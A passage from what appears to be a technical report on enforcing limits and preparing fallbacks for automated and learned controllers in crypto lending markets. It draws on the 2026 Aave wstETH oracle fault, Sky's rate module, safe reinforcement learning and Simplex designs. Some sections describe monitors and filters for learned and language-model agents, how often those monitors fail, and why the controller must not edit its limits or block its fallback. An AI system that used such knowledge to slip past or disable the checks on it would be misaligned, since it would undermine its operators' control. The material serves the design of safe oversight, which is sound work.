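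A small error was enough because many of the borrowers used Aave's E-Mode, which allows large loans when the borrowed asset and the collateral normally move together. Suppose a borrower has $100 of wstETH, owes $93 in ether, and may owe up to 95% of the collateral's value. When Aave marks the collateral down to $97.15, the borrower's limit falls from $95 to $92.29. Others may then liquidate the position by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral at a discount. The error exposed every E-Mode borrower with a safety margin below about 2.9% to liquidation.

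Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, worth about $26 million according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). Most of that repaid the borrowers' own debts, so their loss was much smaller. By Chaos Labs' figures, about 382 ether of the loss came from the low price and about 116 from the usual liquidation bonuses and fees. The first figure matches a simple calculation, since 10,938 wstETH were worth about 13,440 ether, and 2.85% of that is 383. The pools had no bad loans. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunds of 512 ether, or roughly $1 million, of which about 358 would come from Aave's treasury after recoveries.

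Aave's Core and Prime markets on Ethereum share a wstETH price feed, so one update affected both. A loss calculation for a shared feed has to include every market that uses it. Fast detection did little good. LlamaRisk says in its *Post-Mortem*, a reply to the one by Chaos Labs, that it noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes.

This was a configuration fault in an automated system. The wrong value came from a lookup and a fixed limit, and there is no evidence that a learned policy was at fault. No attacker caused it. The liquidators profited by doing what anyone may do under Aave's rules when a loan looks unsafe.

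### Why one update was not enough

Raising the ratio from 1.1572 to 1.2282 takes an increase of 6.1%. Two updates of 3% reach 1.2277, just short of the target, so the agent needed three updates over at least six days. The timestamp had to match the ratio in each update. From the published figures, the growth limit was about 8.7% a year. To produce the agent's intended cap, the first update would have needed a timestamp about 135 days old, and the second a timestamp about ten days old. Only the third could have used the normal timestamp, which is seven days old.

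Chaos Labs planned a fix of this kind, in which its system would calculate a timestamp that gives the intended cap with whatever ratio the contract allows. The actual date on which the wstETH ratio was 1.1919 would not have worked, because it was more than a year earlier and the contract rejects timestamps more than 180 days old.

The agent could also have submitted no change instead of a partial one. EtherWorld's *Aave Oracle Misconfiguration Triggers 345 ETH Liquidations* reports that the contract first rejected the full value. The system then submitted the highest ratio allowed, which is known as clipping. Clipping only one of two linked values makes them inconsistent. The same limit would then have stopped the agent from correcting the ratio for another three days, so people had to set it by hand.

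### Two accounts of the cause

Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk agree on the mechanism but not on where the fault lay. In its post-mortem, Chaos Labs blamed mismatched settings in Aave's contract and found no flaw in the design of the cap or of its own off-chain system. In a follow-up, it called the problem an integration gap between the contract and that system, and accepted responsibility as the operator. It also defended the 3% limit, arguing that the wstETH rate moves by only 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so a 6.1% move could arise only because nobody had refreshed the snapshot for over a year.

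LlamaRisk attributes the fault to the off-chain system. The contract's 3% limit was known and fixed, and Chaos Labs' system was responsible for producing updates within it. LlamaRisk adds that a simulation before launch would have caught the fault, and that outsiders could not inspect the agent's code.

LlamaRisk has the better case on the immediate cause. Chaos Labs had proposed the agent because snapshots went stale, so an old snapshot was foreseeable, and likely at the first update. The looser limit in the original proposal would have allowed an increase of 5%, which would still have left the cap about 1% below the live rate. But both firms had a stake in the answer. Chaos Labs ran the system that failed, and LlamaRisk used its reply to ask for the power to co-sign future changes.

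The contract was still partly at fault, because it accepted two inconsistent values. A later proposal by LlamaRisk (2026) lists the checks each update must pass. The new ratio cannot be zero or above the live rate, and the timestamp must be newer than the old one and within an allowed age. None of these checks compares the resulting cap with the live rate.

A rule that every new cap must exceed the live rate would have stopped the update. When users asked for protection against sudden downward errors, Chaos Labs replied that the cap must be able to fall below the live rate, because an attacker would inflate the live rate. That is true of the cap's everyday operation, but it does not justify accepting a bad update. If an attacker inflates the live rate and the rule blocks an update, the old cap stays in force and still limits the damage. The main drawback is that the agent could not tighten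 a loose cap during such an attack. Chaos Labs planned to add a similar check to its off-chain system, with a margin for expected growth.

### The opposite danger

Chaos Labs announced in early April 2026 that it would stop working for Aave. Its transition plan turned off the automated systems for interest rates and for deposit and borrowing caps, and left parameter changes to people.

By 28 April, LlamaRisk was warning that some price caps were too loose. It listed 21 markets in which an inflated exchange rate could already, or soon could, leave loans without enough collateral. The cap for wstETH on Polygon still used a snapshot from February 2024 and was 13.8% above the live rate. On Ethereum, the cap for sUSDe, a dollar-based token that earns interest, was 52% above the live rate, partly because its growth limit was 50% a year. If someone inflated the sUSDe rate to its cap, $100 of the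 token would count as $152 and could support up to about $143 of debt. LlamaRisk proposed new snapshots for all 21 markets and a growth limit of 11.17% for sUSDe on Ethereum.

These figures suggest that the cap has to stay above the live rate, or honest borrowers lose collateral. If loans can reach 95% of the collateral's value, the cap also has to stay less than about 5% above the live rate, or an inflated price can support a loan larger than the collateral is worth. The old snapshots left many caps well above this range, and the March update put the wstETH cap below it. The 3% limit restricted how far one input could move, but the resulting cap was what needed to stay within the range.

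### Sky's limits on interest rates

Sky uses a simpler set of limits. Its SP-BEAM module, which is not a learned controller, changes stability fees (the interest that borrowers pay) and savings rates (the interest that holders of Sky's dollar-pegged tokens receive). According to an overview that Block Analitica wrote with Sky, one party proposes a change, another reviews it and an approved operator carries it out. The module replaced votes held every other week, which were slow in volatile markets and could lead to larger adjustments.

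Each rate has a minimum, a maximum and a largest step, and all the rates share one waiting period. At launch in April 2025, the minimum was 2% for most rates and 0% for the rest, the maximum was 30%, the largest step was four percentage points and the waiting period was 16 hours. Sky's voters can also halt the module without the usual delay, which was then 18 hours.

We can apply the same loss calculation to these values. Suppose the right savings rate is 5%, and a mistaken or dishonest operator raises it as fast as possible. The seventh update, four days after the first, takes it to the 30% maximum. For each billion dollars in savings, Sky would overpay by about $73,000 in the first 16 hours and $1.5 million over the four days. At the maximum, the overpayment is about $685,000 a day. The limit on step size and the wait between updates give people several days to react, but the range is too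 wide to limit the loss much if they don't.

The launch values also let both savings rates and stability fees rise to 30% in steps of four points, although raising the savings rate costs Sky money and raising stability fees brings money in. A lower maximum for savings rates would reduce the worst loss without restricting fees. ChainSecurity points out that the shared wait can also delay a change that makes the system safer if the operator has just changed any other rate. An operator can even start the wait by resubmitting the current rates unchanged, a weakness Sky knew about and accepted.

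ChainSecurity also found a way around the step limit in the first version of the code. The module checked each change in a batch separately, so an operator could list the same rate twice. With a step limit of ten points, one batch could take a rate from 10% to 20% and then to 30%. Sky fixed this by requiring entries in ascending order, which rules out duplicates. A rate limit should apply to the total change over the period, however many requests the operator splits it into.

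Another finding resembles the Aave fault. Suppose a rate stands at 10%, and Sky's voters set its range to 12% to 14% with a step limit of one point. Under the first version of the module, the operator could not change the rate, because 11% would be outside the range and 12% would exceed the step limit. Sky gave the range priority. The module now measures the step from the nearest end of the range, so the operator could go straight from 10% to 13%. That three-point jump is larger than the step limit was meant to allow, but it brings the rate into the range the voters chose. Aave's contract had no such rule for a target more than one step away, and the agent submitted half of a change that was safe only if made in full.

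## Enforcing the limits

A limit on a learned controller can be part of what the policy learns, or a separate program can check every setting before it takes effect. A policy that has learned the limit can account for it when choosing settings, but may still exceed it if doing so increases its reward or if the data differ from its training data. A separate check works regardless of what the policy has learned, as long as the policy can't change or bypass it.

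### Limits the policy learns

Reinforcement learning usually models its problem as a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and looks for the policy that solves

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

For a lending pool, the cost might be the number of percentage points by which utilisation exceeds 95%. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem for policies that learn from a fixed log. The expected cost is then also estimated from the log, so it is subject to the same kind of gaps as in the Aave log in the first section.

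A limit on expected cost can allow rare but very large costs. Suppose the operators allow an average cost of 1 a day. A policy that costs 1 every day meets the limit, and so does a policy that costs 0 on 99 days and 100 on one day. If a cost of 10 in a single day would bankrupt the pool, the second policy is useless. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Some methods limit a percentile of the cost instead of the average, but *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that these limits still apply to whole runs and can leave particular states unsafe. A stricter version, surveyed in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), applies the limit at every step. It rules out the day that costs 100, but training still has to produce a policy that obeys the limit.

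Lagrangian methods, a common way to train such policies, subtract λ × cost from the reward and raise λ while the average cost is too high. If crossing the limit earns 5 and has a cost of 1, the policy crosses it at λ = 3 and stops at λ = 6. But training raises λ above 3 only after the policy has violated the limit, and in a live market those violations would harm participants. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that these methods often work well but cannot guarantee safety at any given time.

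### Code the policy cannot change

A separate program receives the policy's proposed setting and writes a permitted one. This program can be a short, fixed formula that people can read and test. Sky's rate module and Aave's contract enforce limits this way, though the systems they limit are not learned policies.

To keep enforcement separate from the policy, only the enforcement program should hold the key that changes the parameter, and neither the policy nor its retraining code should have permission to edit the limits. The program also needs its own record of the last setting and when it took effect. If it relies on the policy to report the last setting, a wrong report can allow a change that exceeds the rate limit.

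The enforcement program does not need access to the policy's internals. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter for language-model agents from three parts: a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies an alternative, and a rule for switching between them. The same filter protected several driving agents without access to their weights. In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. The filter's fallback policy succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, also succeeded from seven.

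A line of code that refuses to pay more than $50 would never have overspent, although it might have left the shopper with nothing. The filter is also a learned program and makes mistakes. In a driving simulation, it flagged only 56% of the actions that led to failure. Operators should therefore enforce a limit with a fixed formula wherever they can write one, and use a learned filter as an extra layer.

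### Clipping and projection

Clipping turns a proposed rate of 14% into 10% when 10% is the maximum. The Aave agent applied it to its ratio. Clipping is enough to limit one parameter, but clipping several parameters separately can break a limit that applies to them jointly.

Suppose a controller divides a subsidy budget between two programmes and must keep 2% in reserve, so the two shares may sum to at most 0.98. The policy proposes 0.60 and 0.50. Each is an acceptable share by itself, so clipping changes neither, and the total is 1.10. Projection instead finds the allowed pair (x, y) that minimises

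(x − 0.60)² + (y − 0.50)²

The excess is 0.12. The smallest total adjustment takes half of it from each share, which gives 0.54 and 0.44. Proportional scaling multiplies both shares by 0.98/1.10. The results are close for this proposal, but not when one share is small:

| Proposed shares | Clip each to 0–0.98 | Projection | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.50 (sum 1.10) | 0.54 and 0.44 | 0.535 and 0.445 |
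| 1.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.02 (sum 1.00) | 0.98 and 0.00 | 0.96 and 0.02 |

Projection subtracts the same amount from both programmes and can reduce the smaller one to zero, while scaling cuts both by the same percentage. An operator could also cap each share at 0.49, which makes clipping safe but rules out harmless splits such as 0.70 and 0.20.

Scaling doesn't work for every joint limit. In the previous section's example of a 6% borrowing rate and a 5.5% deposit rate, the deposit rate can be at most 0.8 times the borrowing rate. Scaling can't fix this because it leaves the ratio of the two rates unchanged. Projection moves them to the nearest permitted setting, 6.34% and 5.07%, so borrowers pay more because of the controller's mistake. If the operator doesn't want that, the program can keep the borrowing rate at 6% and cut the deposit rate to 4.8%. The nearest permitted setting isn't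 always the best one, and which setting is nearest depends on the units of each parameter.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the allowed settings form a convex set, meaning that every point between two allowed settings is also allowed. Without this property, two allowed settings can be equally close to the proposal, and a tiny change in the proposal can make the output jump from one to the other.

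### Shielding

Clipping and projection onto fixed limits check only the current setting, while a shield also checks whether that setting leaves a safe way to continue. Suppose a subsidy programme has $100,000 left for four days and must pay at least $20,000 a day to keep its suppliers. The policy proposes to spend $50,000 today, which a daily cap of $50,000 allows. This would leave $50,000 for three days that need at least $60,000, a shortfall no later decision could fix. A shield works backwards from that shortfall and blocks any spending above $40,000 today.

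Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, stress that a shield guarantees safety only within its model. If suppliers really need $25,000 a day, the programme can safely spend at most $25,000 today, and a shield that allows $40,000 is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds the model automatically, computes the risk of every action in every state, and hides the unsafe actions from the policy. Its demonstrations use small grid worlds with lava, where the simulator already contains the rules, whereas someone has to estimate the rules of a lending market.

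Few economic failures are avoidable, so operators may want to limit their probability instead. A simple shield might allow any action that adds a small risk. But ten decisions that each carry an independent 2% chance of failure together carry about an 18% chance of at least one failure. Heck and colleagues show that shields of this type give no overall guarantee.

They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. To put their argument in market terms, suppose the market becomes busy or quiet with equal probability, a risky setting causes failure in either state, and operators accept a 50% chance of failure. A policy that uses the risky setting in only one state meets the limit, but a policy that uses it in both always fails. When the market is busy, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in a quiet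 one, so it must either block some policies that meet the limit or allow the one that always fails.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by making the policy decide in advance, with each action, how to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. For example, it could assign 100% to a busy market and 0% to a quiet one, which averages 50%, and the shield would then enforce that choice. They prove that, under mild assumptions and within the model, this design allows every safe policy and no unsafe one.

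### When the controller doesn't know about the limit

Outside enforcement can cause a fault if the controller gets no feedback on which setting took effect. Many rule-based controllers set their output from a running total of past errors. Suppose the total is the number of cents to add to the usual subsidy, and a separate program limits the addition to 10 cents. During a long shortage, the error is +1 an hour, and the total reaches 20 while the limit holds the output at 10. When the shortage ends, the error becomes −1 an hour, but the output stays at its limit for ten more hours while the total falls back to 10. This is called integrator wind-up. If the subsidy covers 10,000 units an hour, the delay costs $10,000.

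The standard correction is to stop adding errors while the output is at its limit and the error would push it further out. The total then stops at 10, and the subsidy falls to 9 cents in the first hour after the shortage. Another version resets the total after each step to match the output that took effect. The token-buyback controller of Cheng and colleagues likewise stops accumulating error while its treasury is empty. The toy lending rule from the first section can also wind up if "old rate" means the controller's last proposal rather than the rate borrowers paid.

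A learned controller also needs the applied setting in its data. Suppose it proposes raising a rate from 5% to 14%, but a limit holds the rate to 10%, and borrowers repay 30 million, or 6 million per point. If the log records the proposed 14% instead of the applied 10%, the estimate is only 3.3 million per point. A controller that sets its gain from this estimate will react almost twice as strongly as it should. The log should keep both settings, and the controller should use the applied one to estimate how people respond.

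### Training behind the filter

A policy that trained without limits may perform poorly behind a filter, because it has learned to rely on settings that the filter rejects. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight path, part of which lay outside the permitted area. The maximum score was 250. The filter-trained policies also started each training run from a safe position and paid a penalty whenever the filter corrected them:

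| How the policy trained | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best penalty for crossing limits | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, ten times that penalty | 211 | 211 |

Training with the filter improved performance only modestly, especially compared with a policy that had learned to avoid the limits through penalties. On a real drone, the gain over a policy trained without penalties was larger than in the simulation (316 against 264, out of 375), but there was almost no gain over one trained with them (316 against 312). When the researchers removed the filter, the score of the policy trained with it dropped from 214 to 31, because that policy had come to depend on the filter. Operators who loosen or remove a filter should therefore test the policy again, even if it has behaved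 perfectly for months.

The drone that trained without a filter or penalty also moved less smoothly, because the filter kept correcting the forbidden moves it proposed. Engineers call this chattering. The drone scored 16.4 on a measure of how abruptly its commands changed, compared with 7.5 for the policy that trained with the filter and a moderate penalty. In a market, chattering could make a rate jump around for no economic reason.

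Training a controller behind a filter causes a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. With a 10% maximum, proposals of 11%, 14% and 40% all become 10% and earn the same reward, so the reward does not indicate that 11% was nearly right. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared correction, which is 1, 16 and 900 for these three proposals. The filter can also be the last layer of the policy during training. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm in that arrangement, but with a suitable penalty a filter inside the policy could match or beat one outside it. A separate copy of the filter is still necessary in operation, because a layer inside the policy is only as secure as the rest of the policy's code.

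Oh and colleagues prove that training and running a policy behind the same filter doesn't reduce its long-run performance relative to the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. A badly chosen limit can still reduce performance. The theorem also assumes that the filter intervenes only when necessary, that training starts from a safe state, and that the environment's rules never change. In tests on a simulated robot car, a filter that simulated each move in advance prevented all violations, while one that used a neural network to assess moves allowed some. Unlike the robot car's physics, the behaviour of borrowers and drivers can change after training as they learn how the controller works.

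### Limiting what the policy can learn

Enforcement can also apply to each learning update. In a 2026 experiment, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, trained a system to choose which of seven AI agents should handle a financial task. The researchers, both at the bank Santander, worried that a learner would reinforce its early successes until it always chose the same agent. After each task, an evaluator returned +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the system updated itself:

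new parameters = projection of (old parameters + learning rate × reward × direction)

The direction is the change that makes the latest choice more likely. The projection moves the result back inside limits that the learner cannot edit, including a cap on concentration, the average probability of choosing the most favoured agent. Each run lasted 250 steps. These are the results at the higher of two learning rates:

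| Task | Final concentration, no projection | Final concentration, with projection | Average reward, without and with | Steps in which a limit acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.362 and 0.358 | 0.4% |
| Payments monitoring | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.374 and 0.372 | 18.8% |
| Business reviews | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.283 and 0.283 | 0% |

Projection barely reduced reward, but it also had little other effect. One agent still received about 95% of the choices in two tasks, and in the third the system never reached a limit. The paper does not state the value of the concentration cap. It lists a minimum exploration probability of 0.1, but if that applied to each of the seven agents, no agent could be chosen with probability above 0.4, so the minimum must be defined more loosely. A fixed scoring rule with no learning earned more reward than either learner on all three tasks,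 averaging 0.422, 0.436 and 0.288.

The experiment provides little evidence about real markets. The system chose agents rather than prices, and the agents did not change their behaviour to win more work. The evaluator was always right, the rewards were synthetic, and the mix of tasks never changed. The experiment also did not test adversarial feedback, despite the paper's question about whether the limits hold under adversarial conditions. In a market, a participant who could influence the evaluator could steer the learner to the worst setting the limits allow.

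### What guarantees assume about participants

A filter can keep an interest rate below 10% without a model of human behaviour, because the program controls the rate directly. A guarantee about an outcome, such as keeping electricity demand below a line's capacity, depends on how people respond to the price.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Safe Pricing Mechanisms for Distributed Resource Allocation with Bandit Feedback*, developed controllers that learn this response and, with high probability, keep demand within a network's limits at every step. Over T steps, the total shortfall in users' benefit grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. They tested the method on simulated electricity pricing. One version assumes that users are self-interested. *A Safe First-Order Method for Pricing-Based Resource Allocation in Safety-Critical Networks* (2023)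 describes a model of this kind. Each user has a concave utility function, so each extra unit is worth less than the last, and buys the amount that maximises their profit at the posted price.

If the value of extra units falls fast enough, there is a limit to how strongly demand can respond to the price, and this limit makes it possible to guarantee that demand stays within capacity. Suppose demand is 90, capacity is 100, and a one-cent price cut adds at most 5 units. The controller can safely cut the price by 2 cents. If a one-cent cut actually adds 8 units, demand reaches 106 and the guarantee fails. It can also fail if users respond to more than the current price. A group of large buyers could hold back for a week to bring the price down and then all buy at once, much as the airport drivers logged off together to raise their fares.

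Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the single estimate of behaviour with a range of probabilities that should contain the true one. Suppose a pool's records show heavy withdrawals on 50 of 1,000 days. If the days are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a 95% range of about 0.7% to 9.3%. The shield must be safe for the worst probability in the range. More data narrows the range, which lets the shield allow more actions. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates sometimes broke the safety limit, while those based on ranges did not.

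The guarantee covers some strategic behaviour, because it holds even if an adversary chooses a new probability at each step after seeing the history, as long as that probability stays within the range. But the range comes from past frequencies, and a depositor who has never withdrawn everything can still do so tomorrow. For large participants, the range should reflect what they are able to do. In the toy pool with 10 million in cash, this means assuming that a depositor with 8 million may withdraw it all at once. If several depositors with 15 million between them could coordinate, no interest rate would guarantee that the pool can pay them before borrowers have time to respond. The operators would need more cash in reserve or a limit on withdrawals.

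## Preparing a fallback

Limits keep a learned controller's settings within a range, but a setting inside the range can still be wrong for hours. Operators therefore need a fallback, which is a simpler controller or a fixed setting that takes over when they no longer trust the learned one. They should choose it in advance, because there is little time to design one during a crisis.

### The Simplex design

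Control engineers have a standard design for a fallback, called Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in 2001. Normally, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system. A decision module watches the system and hands control to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The aircraft's normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary software can handle.

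The simple controller can perform worse than the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a fallback interest rate can earn a pool less money as long as it leaves the pool able to pay its depositors.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it meets every safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system admissible from then on. Switching to the simple controller only when the system is about to become inadmissible is too late. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares this to braking only when the car is about to touch the wall. A common rule is to switch while the state is still recoverable, leaving a margin for how far the state could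 move before the next check.

Suppose a lending pool must never run out of cash, and depositors withdraw at most 3 million an hour. The fallback raises the borrowing rate, but borrowers take three hours to react, after which their repayments match the withdrawals. So the pool needs 9 million in cash when the fallback takes over. If the decision module checks once an hour, the pool can lose another 3 million between checks, so the module has to switch to the fallback when it finds less than 12 million.

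Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller runs on time and works correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a false price causes a learned controller to go wrong, a fallback that reads the same feed will go wrong too, so the fallback needs a separate price source or a rule that doesn't use the price.

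### When participants can leave

In a real pool, large depositors can exceed 3 million an hour by withdrawing everything at once. Depositors, unlike an aircraft switched to backup software, may also notice that the fallback has started and conclude that something is wrong, so the switch itself can cause withdrawals.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original design may fail when physical damage changes how the system behaves. A market changes in a similar way when participants leave. If the quickest borrowers have already gone and the rest take six hours to react, the pool needs 18 million at the switch instead of 9 million.

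Foo notes that where engineers lack a precise model, as in chemical plants, they may have to find the recoverable states by experiment. Operators of a lending pool can't stage a run to test whether the pool survives, but they can enforce the assumed limit on withdrawals by capping them at 3 million an hour. The cap makes depositors wait when they need their money, and the pool still depends on borrowers to repay.

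### Comparing the fallbacks

Each common fallback works in some states of the market and does harm in others:

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Last accepted value | A short data outage in a calm market | A fast fall: the pool keeps lending 80 cents against a token that has dropped from $1 to 60 cents |
| Fixed setting | Conditions close to those people chose it for | A lasting change in demand: 10% is too high for the toy pool in normal times and may be too low in a run |
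| Simple formula | Gradual changes, with accurate data | False inputs, or a run that continues after the formula has reached its highest rate |
| Human decision | Unusual cases with hours to spare | A crisis that unfolds in minutes, especially at night |
| Halt | An attack in progress, or a price nobody can trust | A run, when depositors need their money, or a fall, when borrowers need to add collateral |

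The last accepted value may itself be the faulty one, so the system should go back to a value from before the trouble began.

A halt can stop all activity in a lending market or only some of it, such as new loans. Suppose a borrower owes $75 against $100 of collateral and may owe up to 80% of the collateral's value. During a full halt, the collateral loses 10% of its value, which lowers the limit to $72. The halt prevents the borrower from repaying the $3 needed to return to the limit, and liquidators can act as soon as the market reopens. A halt on new loans alone would have allowed the repayment. If operators need a full halt, they can give borrowers a grace period before liquidations resume, although the pool then bears any further fall in price.

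The fallback can also depend on the fault. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes several fallback controllers for mobile robots, with safe switching between them. A lending pool could fall back to a rate formula when its data are sound and stop new loans when its price sources disagree. Each extra fallback adds switches that operators have to test.

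### Switching and returning

Some triggers concern the market, such as cash below 12 million, and others concern the controller, such as missing data, a late output or proposals that keep hitting a limit. The section on auditing covers how often these triggers raise false alarms.

If a system leaves the learned controller and returns to it at the same threshold, it can switch back and forth. Suppose a ten-hour wave of withdrawals starts when utilisation is 89%. During the wave, utilisation rises by one point an hour at the learned controller's rate of 6% and falls by one point an hour at the fallback's rate of 14%. After the wave, the 6% rate holds utilisation steady and the 14% rate lowers it by two points an hour. The first system below uses the fallback whenever utilisation is at least 90%. The second also switches to the fallback at 90%, but returns to the learned controller only at 80%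 or lower.

| Hour | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89%, learned | 89%, learned |
| 1 | 90%, fallback | 90%, fallback |
| 2 | 89%, learned | 89%, fallback |
| 3 | 90%, fallback | 88%, fallback |
| 10 | 89%, learned | 81%, fallback |
| 11 | 89%, learned | 79%, learned |

With one threshold, the system switches ten times and borrowers see the rate jump between 6% and 14% every hour, while with two thresholds it switches only twice. The gap between the thresholds prevents repeated switching here because the wave ends before utilisation reaches 80%. In a much longer wave, the second system would also keep switching, but only about once every ten hours. Operators can stop that by requiring a person to approve the return.

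In the classic Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to a neural network and retrain it after it proposes something unsafe. In a market, retraining on data from the incident is risky because a participant may have caused the incident to influence what the controller learns.

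Cutting the rate from 14% back to 6% in one move could start another wave. It could instead fall by one point an hour over eight hours. The learned controller should start from the rate borrowers actually pay. The switch into the fallback usually has to be faster than the ordinary limits on rate changes allow, so the enforcement program needs a separate permission for the fallback's setting, with its own loss calculation.

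An automatic trigger or any one person on duty should be able to start the fallback, while returning to the learned controller could require two people. The controller shouldn't be able to block or end the fallback. Anyone who can trigger the fallback also knows the next rate before other traders do, so they should not trade in that market.

The fallback also needs a rule for pending transactions. Someone may request a loan at 6% just before the rate jumps to 14%. If each request expires after a few minutes and includes the highest rate the borrower will accept, the system can automatically reject it once it expires or the rate exceeds that limit. The system should keep accepting repayments and extra collateral, since both reduce risk. Participants who have already done the work for a subsidy should receive the old rate, or they will be slow to respond to the next subsidy increase.

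### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker who would profit from the fallback's setting has a reason to trigger it. For example, suppose a pool has 100 million in deposits and 88 million in loans, and its learned controller charges the same rates as the illustrative curve from the first section, 12% at 88% utilisation and 19% at 95%. The alarm goes off at 95% utilisation, and people take a day to review it. We assume that nobody else reacts and that the protocol keeps none of the interest.

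If the fallback is a fixed 6%, a borrower with a 20 million loan can borrow another 7 million for an hour to set off the alarm. The extra interest comes to at most about $310. The borrower then saves six percentage points on 20 million for a day, or about $3,300. Other fallbacks create other incentives:

| Fallback | Who gains | How they trigger it | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 6% | Borrower of 20 million | Borrows 7 million more for an hour | $3,300 |
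| Fixed 20% | Lender of 20 million | Withdraws 7.4 million for an hour | $3,900 |
| Last accepted rate | Borrower of 20 million | Repays 8 million, waits for the rate to drop to 4%, then borrows 15 million | $4,400 |
| The curve itself | Nobody | | $0 |

The last accepted rate does worst because the attacker can choose it. The curve gives nothing away in this example because it charges the same 12% as the learned controller once the attacker has repaid the extra loan. In general, a borrower's daily gain is

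loan × (current rate − fallback rate) / 365

minus the cost of setting off the alarm. Operators can apply this to past data to find the days on which the two rates were far apart. They also need to repeat the earlier analysis of withholding and false data for the fallback, since the curve has its own weaknesses.

A delay before the alarm takes effect is a poor defence here. With the fixed 6% fallback, the attacker's extra interest would exceed the day's saving only after utilisation had stayed at 95% for more than ten hours, and a real run could empty the pool in that time.

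### Aave's freeze in April 2026

In April 2026, people with emergency powers froze part of Aave during a run, though no learned controller was involved. An attacker had exploited the bridge that moves rsETH, a token representing locked-up ether, between blockchains. According to CryptoPotato's *Aave Outlines Steps to Rebuild rsETH Collateral*, the attack released 116,500 rsETH. The *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* on Aave's forum lists 89,567 rsETH as collateral for loans that included 82,650 WETH, a tradable form of ether, worth about $191 million.

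| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, about 19:00 | Aave's Protocol Guardian, which holds the emergency powers, freezes rsETH |
| 19:12 to 19:17 | A wallet linked to the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun withdraws $274 million in a dollar-pegged token |
| About 19:30 | The cash in Aave's WETH reserves runs out |
| 19 April, 02:28 | The Guardian freezes WETH |
| About 21 April | WETH reopens on the main Ethereum market, but users can't borrow against it |
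| Around the start of May | A depositor on the Base network is still asking when frozen ether will be released |

The Merkle's *Aave Freeze Sparks Immediate Exit of $274M* (2026) reports the withdrawal and the reopening. Blockchain News reports that the WETH freeze came nearly seven hours after the reserves ran out. Neither is a strong source. CryptoPotato later listed the main Ethereum market among those that would stay frozen during the recovery, which conflicts with the reopening unless Aave froze that market again.

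The first freeze came quickly but could not bring back the borrowed WETH. The second covered six markets, and *rsETH incident* (2026), another thread on Aave's forum, describes it as a precaution. It harmed WETH depositors, including people who had never held rsETH. The Merkle reports that Aave paused withdrawals across the platform, but a commenter on the *rsETH Incident Report* describes bots that could withdraw whenever a borrower repaid. That suggests withdrawals were allowed but the pools had no cash. The freeze also limited new deposits, which could have provided cash for withdrawals. One large depositor sold receipts for 17,400 ether at a 1.8% loss, about $720,000, to get out.

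The same commenter objected to reopening the main market, arguing that it would speed up withdrawals and leave those who remained with a larger share of the loss. Suppose a pool has lost 10 million of its 100 million. If depositors with 50 million withdraw it all, the rest lose 20% instead of 10%. Halting all withdrawals would share the loss evenly, but it would keep people from withdrawing money they need. Another commenter on the *rsETH Incident Report* thought that even a small shared loss was unfair to depositors on the Linea network who had never taken on rsETH's risk.

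People also had to intervene outside the frozen markets. According to a later post under the *rsETH Incident Report*, the Arbitrum network's Security Council had seized 30,766 ether from the attacker by 03:35 on 21 April, more than two days after the first freeze. CryptoPotato says the recovery plan would also temporarily change the price of rsETH so that liquidators could close the remaining positions. Earlier sections treat this kind of price override as a danger, but here it would be deliberate and made through a vote.

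### A safe default for every action

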